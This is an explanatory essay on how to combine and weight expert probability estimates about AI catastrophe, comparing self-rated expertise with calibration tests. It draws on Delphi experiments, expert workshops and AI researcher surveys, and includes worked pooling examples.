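# Weighting experts on AI questions by self-rated competence or by measured calibration

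## Why the weights matter and what the two measures capture

When experts give different probabilities for the same event, anyone who needs a single figure has to decide each expert's weight, which is the share their answer gets in that figure. A panel can weight all its members equally, or it can give more weight to those who seem to know the subject better or to judge it better. It can base those weights on the experts' ratings of their own familiarity with the subject, or on their results on test questions whose answers the analyst can check.

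Where experts roughly agree, the choice of method changes little. On the dangers of AI they are very far apart.

### How far the experts disagree

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe from well-known people in the field. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99.9% and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano at 46%. Of two machine-learning pioneers, Yoshua Bengio puts it at 20% and Yann LeCun below 0.01%. The estimates differ partly because "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or a wider class of catastrophe.

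Asking everyone the same question only partly narrows the spread of answers. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how likely it is that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The 1,321 people who answered that version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean counts every respondent's number equally, while the median is the middle respondent's answer, and here the mean is about three times the median. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares these figures with the answers of a Harvard audience, whose mean on nearly the same question was 50.5% before the event began. The gap shows how much a group figure can depend on who is in the group, but it doesn't measure anyone's error, because the audience had chosen to attend and answered more than two years after the researchers.

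The pattern extends beyond extinction. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half the variation in their panel's forecasts about AI came from disagreement between experts and about half from each expert's own uncertainty. Some of the disagreement probably reflects different expectations about the pace of progress. In a later survey of the same panel, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. (A catastrophe here kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years.) Two experts who agree on both figures would still give different overall answers if they disagreed about how fast progress will be.

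Weighting by accuracy makes sense only if the experts disagree about facts. If they differed over what sort of future is desirable, no test of their predictions could settle whose view should count for more. *Why They Disagree* (2025) examined opposing experts' arguments and found that disputes over existential risk are mostly causal and predictive. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for instance, disagree about whether people can keep advanced AI controllable as it develops and whether they could recover from its failures. Sarma, Bhatt et al. (2026) observe in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that even colleagues with similar training who work from the same data often disagree widely about how soon advanced AI will come and how dangerous it will be.

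Some critics would rather drop the numbers altogether. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) discusses an estimate by Anthropic's head of alignment science that AI has a more than 10% chance of killing all humans within a decade. She argues that no data support such a figure and that its numerical form makes it seem more authoritative than it is. Weighting the experts cannot supply the missing data. A calibration test can only check whether, on other questions, events that a person gives a 10% chance happen about one time in ten.

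### The linear pool

The usual way to combine probabilities is a weighted average, called the linear pool:

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ = Σ wᵢpᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability that expert i states and wᵢ is that expert's weight. The weights are nonnegative and add up to 1. The name comes from Stone's *The Opinion Pool* (1961). Suppose three experts put the chance of some AI catastrophe at 1%, 5% and 40%.

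| Weights on the 1%, 5% and 40% answers | Calculation | Pooled answer |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | (1 + 5 + 40) / 3 | 15.3% |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.6 + 1.5 + 4.0 | 6.1% |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.1 + 1.5 + 24.0 | 25.6% |

The experts give the same answers in every row. The pooled answer more than quadruples from the second row to the third because the weights are swapped.

High answers also affect the pooled estimate more than low ones. In the second row, the most worried expert has a tenth of the weight but supplies 4.0 of the 6.1 percentage points. Without that expert, and with the other two weighted in the same proportion, the estimate falls to 2.3%. If all three stay in and the least worried expert, who has the most weight, says 0.01% instead of 1%, that hundredfold change lowers the estimate only from 6.1% to 5.5%. So for small probabilities, the practical question is usually how much weight the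 most worried experts should get.

Kevin McConway gave a formal reason for averaging experts' probabilities instead of combining them with another formula. Take three outcomes: an AI catastrophe, a catastrophe from another cause, and no catastrophe. One expert gives them 10%, 10% and 80%, and a second gives 40%, 10% and 50%. An analyst who wants the chance of any catastrophe can pool the experts' probabilities first and then add the two kinds of catastrophe together, or add first and then pool. The equal-weight average is 35% either way. A geometric pool, which multiplies the two experts' probabilities for each outcome, takes the square root and rescales the results to total 100%, gives 32.2% if the analyst pools first and 33.3% if the analyst adds first. McConway proved that, with three or more outcomes, only a linear pool, which is a weighted average, always gives the same answer in either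 order.

His proof leaves open where the weights should come from and what they mean. Genest and McConway (1990), in *Allocating the weights in the linear opinion pool*, reviewed several earlier interpretations. For example, a weight might express confidence in a person's knowledge or summarise that person's past performance. A self-rating fits the first interpretation and a test score fits the second.

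### Accuracy, calibration and informativeness

The target question is the one the panel was convened to answer, and its answer is not yet known. A seed question is one whose answer the analyst can check, now or soon, but the experts cannot look up. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) gives an example from public health. The target question is what share of children in Europe will be unvaccinated in 2030. The seed questions are about the same share in 2015–2018, which the experts estimate in November 2019, a month before the World Health Organization's report on it is due.

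An expert's answers to seed questions can be judged on accuracy, calibration and informativeness. For a quantity, *accuracy* is how close the expert's best estimate is to the real value. For a yes-or-no event, a common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. *Calibration* is how well stated probabilities match how often things happen. Events given 20% should occur about a fifth of the time, and 90% ranges should contain the true value about nine times in ten. *Informativeness* is how much an answer narrows the possibilities. An expert who answers every question about a percentage with "90% sure that it lies between 5 and 95, and as likely above 50 as below" gives the analyst no information.

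A forecaster can easily have one of these qualities without the other. For example, two forecasters might answer 100 yes-or-no questions, of which 20 turn out "yes". One knows nothing about the individual cases but knows the base rate, the overall frequency of "yes", and states 20% every time. The other, an expert in the subject, calls 20 questions likely and the remaining 80 unlikely. The expert's sorting is imperfect but informative, since half of the likely group turn out "yes", compared with one in eight of the rest.

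| Who answers | Stated probabilities | What happens | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-rate forecaster | 20% on all 100 | 20 of 100 come true | 0.160 |
| Overconfident expert | 99% on 20 questions, 1% on 80 | 10 of the 20 and 10 of the 80 come true | 0.196 |
| Same expert, well calibrated | 50% on 20 questions, 12.5% on 80 | 10 of the 20 and 10 of the 80 come true | 0.138 |

The base-rate forecaster is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell one case from another. The overconfident expert scores worse despite being able to distinguish cases, because wrong forecasts made at 99% confidence carry such a large penalty. With the same knowledge and less extreme probabilities, the expert scores better than the base-rate forecaster.

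Forecasters often start from a base rate and then adjust it. In a post on possible precursors of existential risk, the forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) converted a rate of four pandemics per hundred years into a 33.5% chance of at least one in ten years (1 − 0.96¹⁰ = 0.335). The group then listed reasons to go lower, such as antibiotics and the lessons of COVID, and reasons to go higher, such as bird flu. Any advantage from knowing the subject has to come from adjustments like these.

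Overconfidence like that of the imaginary expert may well be common, though the evidence is indirect. Hanea and Nane plotted the calibration scores of 322 experts from pre-2006 studies that used Cooke's classical model, the best-known method of weighting by seed questions. The score is the p-value of a statistical test, and about 73% of the experts scored below 0.05, a customary threshold for acceptable calibration. Analysts had recruited these experts for their knowledge of the subject. However, a low score can result from ranges that are too narrow or from ranges that are all too high or all too low, so the score alone does not identify the fault.

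Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that a weighted average of two or more distinct calibrated forecasts is itself uncalibrated. In the table above, averaging the base-rate forecaster's predictions with the well-calibrated expert's gives 35% for the 20 likely questions, half of which come true. Ranjan and Gneiting therefore recommend adjusting the average afterward, which is necessary even when the weights are good.

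### Subject knowledge and skill at stating uncertainty

The expert in the table has two separate abilities. One is telling likely cases from unlikely ones, which takes knowledge of the subject. The other is expressing that knowledge as a probability without being overconfident or underconfident. A person can have either ability without the other.

A self-rating is meant to measure how much an expert knows. The mathematician Timothy Gowers gave an informal one when he described joining the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) explains that he is not an expert, had thought much less about extinction from AI than about climate change, and until recently had relied on the sort of arguments that specialists answered long ago. This is useful information about his knowledge, but it doesn't show whether things he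 calls 10% likely happen one time in ten. Experts also supply these ratings themselves, so someone who is too sure of their answers may also be too sure of their competence.

A seed test is meant to measure how well people state their uncertainty about a subject. Hanea and Nane insist that it should not be a memory test. Experts don't need to know the exact answers, but they should give ranges that contain them and are narrow enough to be useful. Knowledge still affects the result, because someone who knows little can be calibrated only by giving wide ranges. The method's weak point is its assumption that people who do well on the seed questions will also do well on the target question. In the case of AI catastrophe, the two may have little in common.

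Sarma and colleagues note that AI researchers have expertise in AI but not in forecasting, while superforecasters, generalists with a record of accuracy on short-range questions, have expertise in forecasting but not in AI. They see no empirical basis for weighting one kind of expertise against the other. The weights matter because domain experts in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) rated the risk of extinction from AI much higher than superforecasters did.

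Panels can also weight experts by credentials, peer ratings or specialism. Credentials are easy to check, but they do not separate the people who disagree most. LeCun and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and their estimates differ by a factor of at least 2,000. Peer ratings, in which experts score one another, use colleagues' knowledge of each other's work but may reward reputation. Restricting a question to specialists gives everyone else a weight of zero. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, participants rated the severity of only those AI risks in which they had expertise, and the risk of overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked 20th of 24. When all the experts could name their three top concerns from the full list, the same risk ranked eighth. Both the question and the respondents had changed, so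 the shift is not purely an effect of weighting.

Equal weights are the default, so a self-rating or a seed test is worth using only if it improves on them. People who score well on the measure must also do better on other questions. The measure must also predict accuracy well enough that the weighted pool outperforms the plain average on questions that were not used to set the weights. A measure can meet the first condition without meeting the second. Suppose two experts make independent errors, typically of 10 points for the better one and 12 for the other. Their plain average has a typical error of 7.8 points. The best possible weights, about 0.59 and 0.41, reduce it only to 7.7, and putting all the weight on the better expert raises it to 10.

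## Whether self-rated expertise predicts accuracy

Self-rating is the easiest way to weight a panel because it adds only one column to a questionnaire. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, were testing it by the mid-1960s in their work on the Delphi method. In a Delphi exercise, experts answer a questionnaire separately and anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers, and then revise their own. The group's estimate is usually the median of the final answers.

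### The RAND experiments

In *Improving the Reliability of Estimates Obtained from a Consensus of Experts*, Brown and Helmer-Hirschberg (1964) used participants' ratings of their own competence to compute a group's consensus. The participants, RAND staff, answered almanac questions, which have numerical answers that can be looked up in a reference book. In a typical Delphi study, as described in *Delphi Process* (Brown, 1968), respondents looked over all the questions and rated each from 1 to 4, with 1 for those on which they felt most competent. Because this rating compares questions with one another, someone who knows little about any of them can still give a 1 to the least unfamiliar. Two people with the same rating may therefore know very different amounts.

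Other early studies asked respondents to rate their confidence in an answer, or their confidence relative to some reference group. Dalkey (1967) reviewed this work in *Delphi* and reported that the ratings generally had no significant correlation with how well individuals did. Even so, the more confident respondents, taken as a subgroup, were usually slightly more accurate than the whole group. In Robert Campbell's especially thorough study of business forecasting, the improvement appeared only when he combined two ratings, a ranking of the questions and a statement of confidence. Because it appeared only for that combination, it could easily be luck.

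A much larger set of experiments did not reproduce it. For *The Delphi Method*, Dalkey (1969) collected about 13,000 answers from UCLA students, in 14 groups of 11 to 30, to some 350 almanac questions, such as how many votes John F. Kennedy won in Texas in 1960. In several of the experiments the students also rated their confidence or competence, generally from 1 to 5. In none of these did the students with high ratings form a more accurate subgroup. The correlation between self-rating and accuracy ranged from 0.07 in one group to 0.65 in another. A correlation of 0.65 would be a useful guide to who is more accurate, but an analyst cannot know in advance whether a panel will resemble that group or the one at 0.07.

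The students' behaviour was a somewhat better guide to their accuracy. Those who kept their first answer to a question after seeing the group's median tended to have been closer to the truth than those who changed it. But they also tended to have started near the median, and after the second round the whole group was slightly more accurate than the students who had kept their answers.

The students' self-ratings did help indicate which questions were hard. When two groups answered the same 20 questions, their average self-ratings for each question were strongly correlated (0.81 on average). A group's median answer also tended to be more accurate on questions where its average self-rating was higher.

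Dalkey then combined the average self-rating with the spread of the group's answers. He measured error as the absolute value of the natural logarithm of the ratio of the group's median to the true value, and he also measured spread on a logarithmic scale. The table converts his figures for the two highest self-rating bands into the factor by which the median typically missed the true value. A factor of 1.15 means an error of about 15%.

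| Average self-rating | Spread under 0.5 | 0.5–0.99 | 1.0–1.49 | 1.5 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5–2.99 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| 3 and over | 1.15 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 4.8 |

A slightly higher average self-rating went with a much smaller error when answers were close together, but the groups that felt more competent did worse when answers were far apart. Dalkey attributed these odd results to the small number of questions with such widely spread answers. Experts on AI risk are widely divided, so it would be useful to know whether the reversal was more than chance.

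Almanac questions, unlike forecasts, have answers that somebody already knows. In *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions*, Dalkey and Brown (1971) therefore asked 151 UCLA students in May 1969 about events one to six months away. For example, they asked how many minutes the first American astronaut to leave the landing module would spend on the surface of the moon (the answer was 135) and how many hijackings to Cuba there would be that summer (12). The students worked in eight groups that each answered 20 questions, and Dalkey and Brown obtained usable answers to 32 of the 40 questions.

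| First-round correlation with the group's error | Average self-rating | Spread of answers | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almanac questions | −0.46 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Prediction questions | −0.60 | 0.63 | 0.67 |

The minus signs mean that higher self-ratings went with smaller errors, and the relation was stronger for forecasts than for almanac questions. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in error that it accounts for. On the forecasts, the spread of answers alone accounts for about 40%, and adding self-ratings raises this to about 45%, so an analyst who already knows the spread learns only a little more from the self-ratings. On the almanac questions, the gain is larger, from 15% to 24%.

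The questions differed enormously in difficulty, which helps explain why students could sort them with even rough ratings of their own knowledge. The groups' estimates of the highest September temperature in the United States were off by about 2%, while their estimates of summer rainfall in Hawaii were off by a factor of about 16.

Agreement became a worse guide to accuracy once the students had seen each other's answers. The spread of answers shrank much more than the error did, and the ratio of error to spread rose on 29 of the 32 questions. An analyst who uses agreement as a sign of accuracy should measure it before the experts see the group's answers.

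### Sorting questions and sorting people

Experts' self-ratings can correctly predict which questions they will answer more accurately, yet wrongly predict which experts will be more accurate. Suppose two experts rate their competence from 1 to 5 on an easy question and a hard one, then answer both.

| | Easy question | Hard question |
|---|---|---|
| Expert A | Rating 3, error 10% | Rating 1, error 40% |
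| Expert B | Rating 5, error 15% | Rating 3, error 60% |

Both experts rate themselves higher on the question they answer more accurately. Their average rating is 4 on the question where their average error is 12.5%, and 2 on the question where it is 50%. But B gives higher self-ratings than A on both questions and is less accurate on both, so weighting the experts by self-rating favours the less accurate one each time.

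A self-rating can be thought of as the sum of the person's general tendency to rate themselves highly, the question's familiarity to everyone, and the person's particular knowledge of it. Averaging over the whole group smooths out differences in tendency and particular knowledge, so the average mostly reflects the question's familiarity. When people are compared on a single question, familiarity is the same for all of them, so differences in their ratings reflect the particular knowledge the analyst wants to measure, mixed with their general tendency to rate themselves highly.

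A panel on AI catastrophe usually has one main target question, and its weights have to distinguish between people, so the RAND finding that held up best cannot help set them. It could still help judge how far to trust the pooled answer. If the panel's average self-rating is much lower for the chance of catastrophe by 2100 than for the price of computing power in two years, the RAND results suggest that the long-range answer should have wider error bars.

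An analyst with many questions can try to isolate knowledge of a particular question by comparing each rating with the same person's usual rating, or by choosing a new subgroup for each question. In RAND's *The Delphi Method, III*, Dalkey, Brown and S. Cochran analysed whether self-ratings are a valid way to select more accurate subgroups. The management researcher Klaus Brockhoff later drew on their work for his hypothesis that groups with higher self-ratings perform better. In *The Performance of Forecasting Groups in Computer Dialogue and Face-to-face Discussion*, he cautioned that their results came from factual questions and that their subjects could compare all the questions before rating any.

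Brockhoff tested people from banking on questions from their field, such as share prices and interest rates. Four groups talked face to face and four communicated through a computer, with 4 to 11 members in each. Nearly all the groups answered ten factual questions and made ten forecasts. Participants saw one question at a time and rated their expertise on it from 1 to 5.

Brockhoff tested whether the people with the smallest errors rated themselves as highly as anyone in their group, and rejected that hypothesis for both factual and forecasting questions and for both kinds of group. Across questions, a group's typical self-rating had no significant relation to its error on factual questions. For forecasts, a relation appeared in only two of the computer groups.

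The failure to sort questions conflicts with the RAND results, perhaps partly because of the study's design. A group of five gives a much noisier average than a group of twenty. The bankers also could not look ahead to see which questions were hardest, and they seldom used the top two points of the scale, so their ratings had little room to vary. Participants gave high ratings even less often where colleagues sometimes asked about their ratings face to face, which suggests that the ratings reflected modesty as well as knowledge.

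Brockhoff also found that the ratings were consistent with participants' years in banking and the fields they had worked in. In the discussions, participants occasionally cited their years of experience to settle a disputed point. He suspected that regularly following the relevant banking statistics would be a better sign of expertise on such narrow questions.

### How experts rate themselves and each other

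Many of these subjects were students, and mature specialists may know their own limits better. In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) studied 123 experts in medicine, epidemiology, animal health, ecology and related fields at six workshops in Australia and New Zealand. The experts briefly introduced themselves. Then, before answering any test questions, each privately scored everyone present, including themselves, on how well they expected that person to do on questions about the workshop's subject. Scores ran from 0 (no expertise) to 10 (highly expert).

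Participants answered between five and ten factual questions, depending on the workshop, from sources such as unpublished experimental results and regulatory databases. For each question, they gave the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess and a level of confidence. In most cases, they then discussed the group's answers and privately gave a second set. Burgman and colleagues rescaled the questions so that no single one dominated, then measured how far each person's best guesses were from the truth on average.

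Across all six workshops, participants' self-ratings correlated at 0.85 with the average ratings their colleagues gave them, even though some participants had just met and knew only what they had heard in a one-minute introduction. In the table, a negative correlation with error means that more highly rated people were more accurate.

| Workshop | Experts compared | Self-rating and peer rating | Peer rating and error, first answers | Peer rating and error, second answers |
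|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity and quarantine | 21 | 0.68 | −0.39 | 0.12 |
| Biosecurity | 24 | 0.68 | 0.22 | −0.01 |
| Frog biology | 13 | 0.85 | 0.19 | −0.47 |
| Public health | 25 | 0.90 | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| Risk analysis | 20 | 0.85 | −0.31 | −0.44 |
| Weed ecology | 14 | 0.94 | −0.37 | −0.33 |

None of the correlations with error is statistically significant, and Burgman and colleagues concluded that status is a poor guide to performance. That is a fair practical judgment, but the figures don't show that status is worthless. Five of the six second-round correlations are negative, although one of those five is practically zero. The groups were so small that only a strong relation could have reached significance. A group of 20 needs a correlation of about 0.44, and the risk-analysis workshop fell just short of that. With more weight on the larger workshops, the six second-round correlations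 average about −0.18, with a 95% interval from −0.36 to just above zero. The first-round average is almost the same. There is most likely a weak link between status and accuracy, perhaps too weak to use.

Some of the link between ratings and accuracy appeared only after discussion. In the frog-biology workshop, the more highly rated people did slightly worse than others at first and clearly better afterward, mainly because several of the most experienced participants improved a great deal after clarifying the questions and hearing other opinions. Experience may help people more in revising an answer than in giving a first one. In nearly every workshop, the average of everyone's second answers was still about as accurate as the most highly rated person's answers, or more accurate.

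The study's evidence about self-ratings is indirect, because it compares accuracy with colleagues' ratings instead. The two kinds of rating correlate at 0.85, which is not high enough to treat them as interchangeable. Since peer ratings correlate at −0.18 with error, the correlation between self-ratings and error could lie anywhere from −0.67 to 0.37. A value near −0.15 would be the natural guess, but the part of a self-rating that colleagues don't share could reflect either private knowledge of one's own gaps or conceit.

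Self-ratings and peer ratings have largely seniority in common. Peer ratings correlated with years of experience in every workshop, at between 0.49 and 0.84. Most people rated themselves slightly lower than their colleagues rated them, and the gap was larger among the less experienced. Weighting by self-rating would therefore favour senior people somewhat more than weighting by peer rating. Participants' experience ranged from none to 50 years, so the weak link with accuracy is not simply due to everyone being equally expert.

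Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested self-ratings directly. They asked 76 people with varied knowledge of the Great Barrier Reef to predict measurements that monitoring programmes would soon report, such as the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on one reef and the catch of coral trout. Participants rated their understanding of five topics from 0 to 10. The researchers tied the scale to concrete activities so that it would not merely reflect years in the job. A 10, for example, meant regularly collecting data, signing off on reports or giving advice on the topic.

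In all five topics, people with higher self-ratings made slightly smaller errors, but the correlations were only 0.01 to 0.17 in size and none was significant. Each topic had only one to four questions, so luck had a large effect on the results. If skill accounts for a tenth of the variation in people's errors on a single question, a true correlation of 0.5 between self-rating and skill would appear as only about 0.16 with one question. With four questions, as in the water-quality topic, it should appear as about 0.28, which would be significant among 76 people. The study is therefore evidence against a strong link between self-rating and skill, but it doesn't rule out a weak or moderate one.

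Other ways of identifying the best participants in advance did no better. Accuracy did not clearly differ by affiliation, age or previous experience giving expert advice on the reef, and colleagues had not nominated any of the most accurate and best-calibrated participants. Women's ranges contained the truth 81% of the time and men's 61%, against a target of 80%. Women's best guesses were also slightly more accurate, but in Dalkey's experiments men were more accurate. Weighting people by sex based on either study would therefore have given worse results in the other.

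Hemming and colleagues suggest that specialists can fall short because, besides knowing their subject, they need to be able to express uncertainty in numbers and adapt what they know to new circumstances. A scale that gives its top score to people who collect data and write reports mainly measures knowledge. On a question about AI systems that nobody has built yet, the ability to adapt that knowledge probably matters more, and a self-rating of familiarity may not capture it.

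### How good a rating has to be

Even a weak link between self-rating and accuracy might seem worth using, since the ratings cost almost nothing. But weighting by a rating can make the pooled answer worse as well as better. Consider four experts whose errors are independent and average out to zero. Two are good, with an error variance of 1 (variance is the average squared error), and two are poor, with a variance of 4. The mean squared error of their weighted average is the sum of each squared weight times that expert's variance:

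Mean squared error = w₁² × 1 + w₂² × 1 + w₃² × 4 + w₄² × 4

Suppose four experts make independent errors, with a variance of 1 for each of two good experts and 4 for each of two poor ones. With equal weights of 0.25, the variance of their average error is 0.625. The best weights are inversely proportional to the variances, at 0.4 for each good expert and 0.1 for each poor one, and reduce it to 0.40. If the ratings reverse the order and the poor experts get 0.4 each, it rises to 1.30. The increase of 0.675 from a wrong ordering is three times the reduction of 0.225 from a right one, so weighting this way helps on average only if the ordering is right more than 75% of the time.

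The ratings could also give the large weights to one good expert and one poor one. The mean squared error is then 0.85, exactly midway between the other two results. The 75% therefore also applies more generally, as at least that share of the large weights must go to good experts, on average, for the ratings to do as well as equal weighting. If the ratings were unrelated to accuracy, the share would be half and the expected error would be 0.85, which is 36% worse than with equal weighting.

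The threshold is the same for two experts, one good and one poor, if the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, so we can compare it with the correlations from the experiments. If ratings and accuracy follow a bivariate normal distribution with correlation r, the probability that the higher-rated of two people is also the more accurate is ½ + arcsin(r)/π.

| Correlation between rating and accuracy | Chance that the higher-rated person is more accurate |
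|---|---|
| 0.07 (lowest in Dalkey's groups) | 52% |
| 0.18 (average across Burgman's workshops, peer ratings) | 56% |
| 0.65 (highest in Dalkey's groups) | 73% |
| 0.71 | 75% |

Even the best of Dalkey's groups falls slightly short. This comparison somewhat understates how well the ratings predict skill, because short tests measure skill imperfectly, which lowers its measured correlation with anything else. If skill accounted for half of the variation in the workshop scores, the correlation of 0.18 would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.25, and the chance would rise from 56% to 58%.

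A more cautious analyst could tilt the weights only slightly toward the higher-rated experts. Giving each higher-rated expert 0.3 and each lower-rated one 0.2 lowers the threshold from 75% to 58%, but it also reduces the benefit. If the ratings are right 58% of the time, the best weights are about 0.27 and 0.23, which lower the expected squared error by about 1%, from 0.625 to 0.619. Dalkey described a similarly small benefit in RAND's earliest forecasting studies, where people who did better on a test of background knowledge made slightly more successful predictions, but the advantage largely disappeared once the researchers combined everyone's answers.

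All of this assumes that the experts err independently. In practice, they read the same papers and may extrapolate from the same trends, so they are often wrong in the same direction. In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) concluded from expert studies with known outcomes that different experts' distances from the truth are modestly dependent on each other. The effect on the threshold depends on which experts share errors.

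| How the four experts' errors are related | Equal weights | Weights right | Weights reversed | Ordering must be right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.625 | 0.40 | 1.30 | 75% |
| All share an extra error with variance 2 | 2.625 | 2.40 | 3.30 | 75% |
| Every pair correlated at 0.5 | 1.44 | 0.92 | 2.27 | 62% |
| Only the two good experts correlated, at 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 1.32 | 92% |

An error that everyone shares in full adds the same amount to every pool's error. The threshold stays at 75%, but perfect weights reduce the squared error by only 9%, compared with 36% when the errors are independent. If the whole field has misjudged how AI will develop, no weighting of its members can correct the error.

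When every pair of errors is equally correlated, averaging cancels less of the error and finding the better people matters more, so the threshold falls. In the last row it rises, because the two good experts nearly duplicate each other and giving them most of the weight discards the independent views of the other two. The ratings there have to be right 92% of the time, and even perfect weights reduce the squared error by only 7%. An AI panel could have a similar problem if the people with the highest self-ratings trained in the same few laboratories and rely on the same evidence.

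## What AI surveys and risk models ask about expertise

Organisers of AI surveys often ask how well people know the subject, but they rarely use the answers as weights. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) compared 111 AI experts' knowledge of safety concepts with their views on risk. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023, who gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for extinction or a similar disaster. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) explained how to build numerical models of AI risks from experts' estimates. The table compares these three papers with the study of 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

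| Study | Measure of expertise | Scale | Effect on weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field | Familiarity with eight named concepts | Five points, from "never heard of it" to "know it well" | None, as Field pooled no probabilities |
| Grace and colleagues | Thought given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines | From "very little" to "a great deal" | None |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | Which risks the experts said they knew | In or out | No say on the severity of other risks |
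| Murray and colleagues | Organisers choose people who know both AI and the risk | No self-rating | Equal weights for everyone chosen |

### Familiarity with safety concepts

Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of machine-learning papers, and about 10% replied. They rated their familiarity with four concepts from machine learning, such as logistic regression, and four from AI safety. One of the safety concepts was instrumental convergence, the idea that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as self-preservation. Only 21% said they knew it well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. (Field's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it at all, which is too low.)

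Participants also rated their agreement with nine statements about AI. The less they knew about instrumental convergence, the more they tended to agree that people overstate catastrophic risks, and the least concerned participants were the least familiar with such ideas. Of those who knew about scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than people), 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it.

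The relationship is weak, though. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. The survey's ten or so safety researchers could have produced nearly all of the correlation. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. If the safety researchers' familiarity averaged 3.5 on a scale from 0 to 4 and everyone else's averaged 1.1, the differences between the two groups alone would give a correlation of about −0.2, even with no relationship between familiarity and concern within either group.

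Even a strong correlation between familiarity with the safety literature and concern about AI would not show who is right. The literature may contain good arguments that make its readers better informed. But people who are already worried about AI are also more likely to read it and to take jobs in the field. Either explanation would produce the correlation, but familiarity would be a reason to trust someone's estimate only under the first.

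In a small experiment within Field's survey, participants read one of four randomly assigned texts, three of them warnings about advanced technology and one an ordinary news article, and then rated the statements again. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. The experiment doesn't settle whether the reading or the concern comes first, because a short excerpt is a weak substitute for years of reading and only 87 people reached this part. Even if the texts had changed many minds, that wouldn't have shown they were correct.

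Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research, and 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely".

Weighting by familiarity would therefore favour one side of the dispute without testing either. The size of the effect depends on how closely the weights track the answers:

Change in the pooled answer = r × (standard deviation of the answers) × (standard deviation of the weights ÷ average weight)

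In the 2023 survey, the answers on extinction had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. If the weights had a standard deviation equal to their average and a correlation (r) of 0.23 with the answers, the pooled answer would rise by about 5 points, from 16% to 21%. Weighting people by their knowledge of machine learning would probably lower the estimate instead, because Field's most concerned participants were slightly less familiar with machine learning concepts. Whether the estimate rose or fell would therefore depend on which vocabulary list was used to set the weights.

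### Thought given to the subject and the wording of questions

In a 2023 AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues asked all respondents how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those who answered "a lot" or "a great deal" gave a median probability of 9% for human extinction or a similar disaster, compared with 5% for those who answered "little" or "very little". Grace and colleagues point out that thinking about a topic presumably improves predictions, but that people may also think about it because they are concerned.

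People who had thought more were not more pessimistic on every question. When asked about the long-run effects of human-level AI, they gave "extremely good" outcomes a median chance of 15%, compared with 10% among the others, and both groups gave "extremely bad" outcomes a median of 5%. But in a separate table in the paper, 71% of those who had thought more gave "extremely bad" outcomes a chance above 10%. That is impossible if their median was 5%, so at least one of the two figures must be wrong.

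Other signs of expertise made little difference. Neither time in the field nor number of citations had a significant effect on when respondents expected human-level AI, and academics and people in industry gave the same median probability of extinction, 5%. Weighting by seniority or citations would therefore barely change the pooled date, whether or not senior researchers forecast better. By contrast, respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected human-level AI 11 years sooner than other respondents, and their median probability of extinction was 10%.

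The wording of a question could change the answers even more. Grace and colleagues randomly gave respondents different versions of several questions.

| What respondents estimated | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 50% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 17, when asked for the years that match given probabilities | 34, when asked for the probabilities that match given years |
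| Year with a 50% chance of full automation | 2047 for all tasks | 2116 for all occupations |
| Average chance of extinction or similar disempowerment | 16.2%, from advances in AI | 19.4%, from people's inability to control advanced AI |

The versions in the second row also differed in other ways. For example, people asked about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons and two other jobs. The answers in the last row are logically inconsistent, because losing control of advanced AI is only one of the ways advances in AI could cause extinction, so extinction from that cause cannot be more likely than extinction from AI advances overall. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since the gap of 3.2 points is about 2.7 times its standard error and there was a similar gap in the 2022 survey (15.7% and 20.5%).

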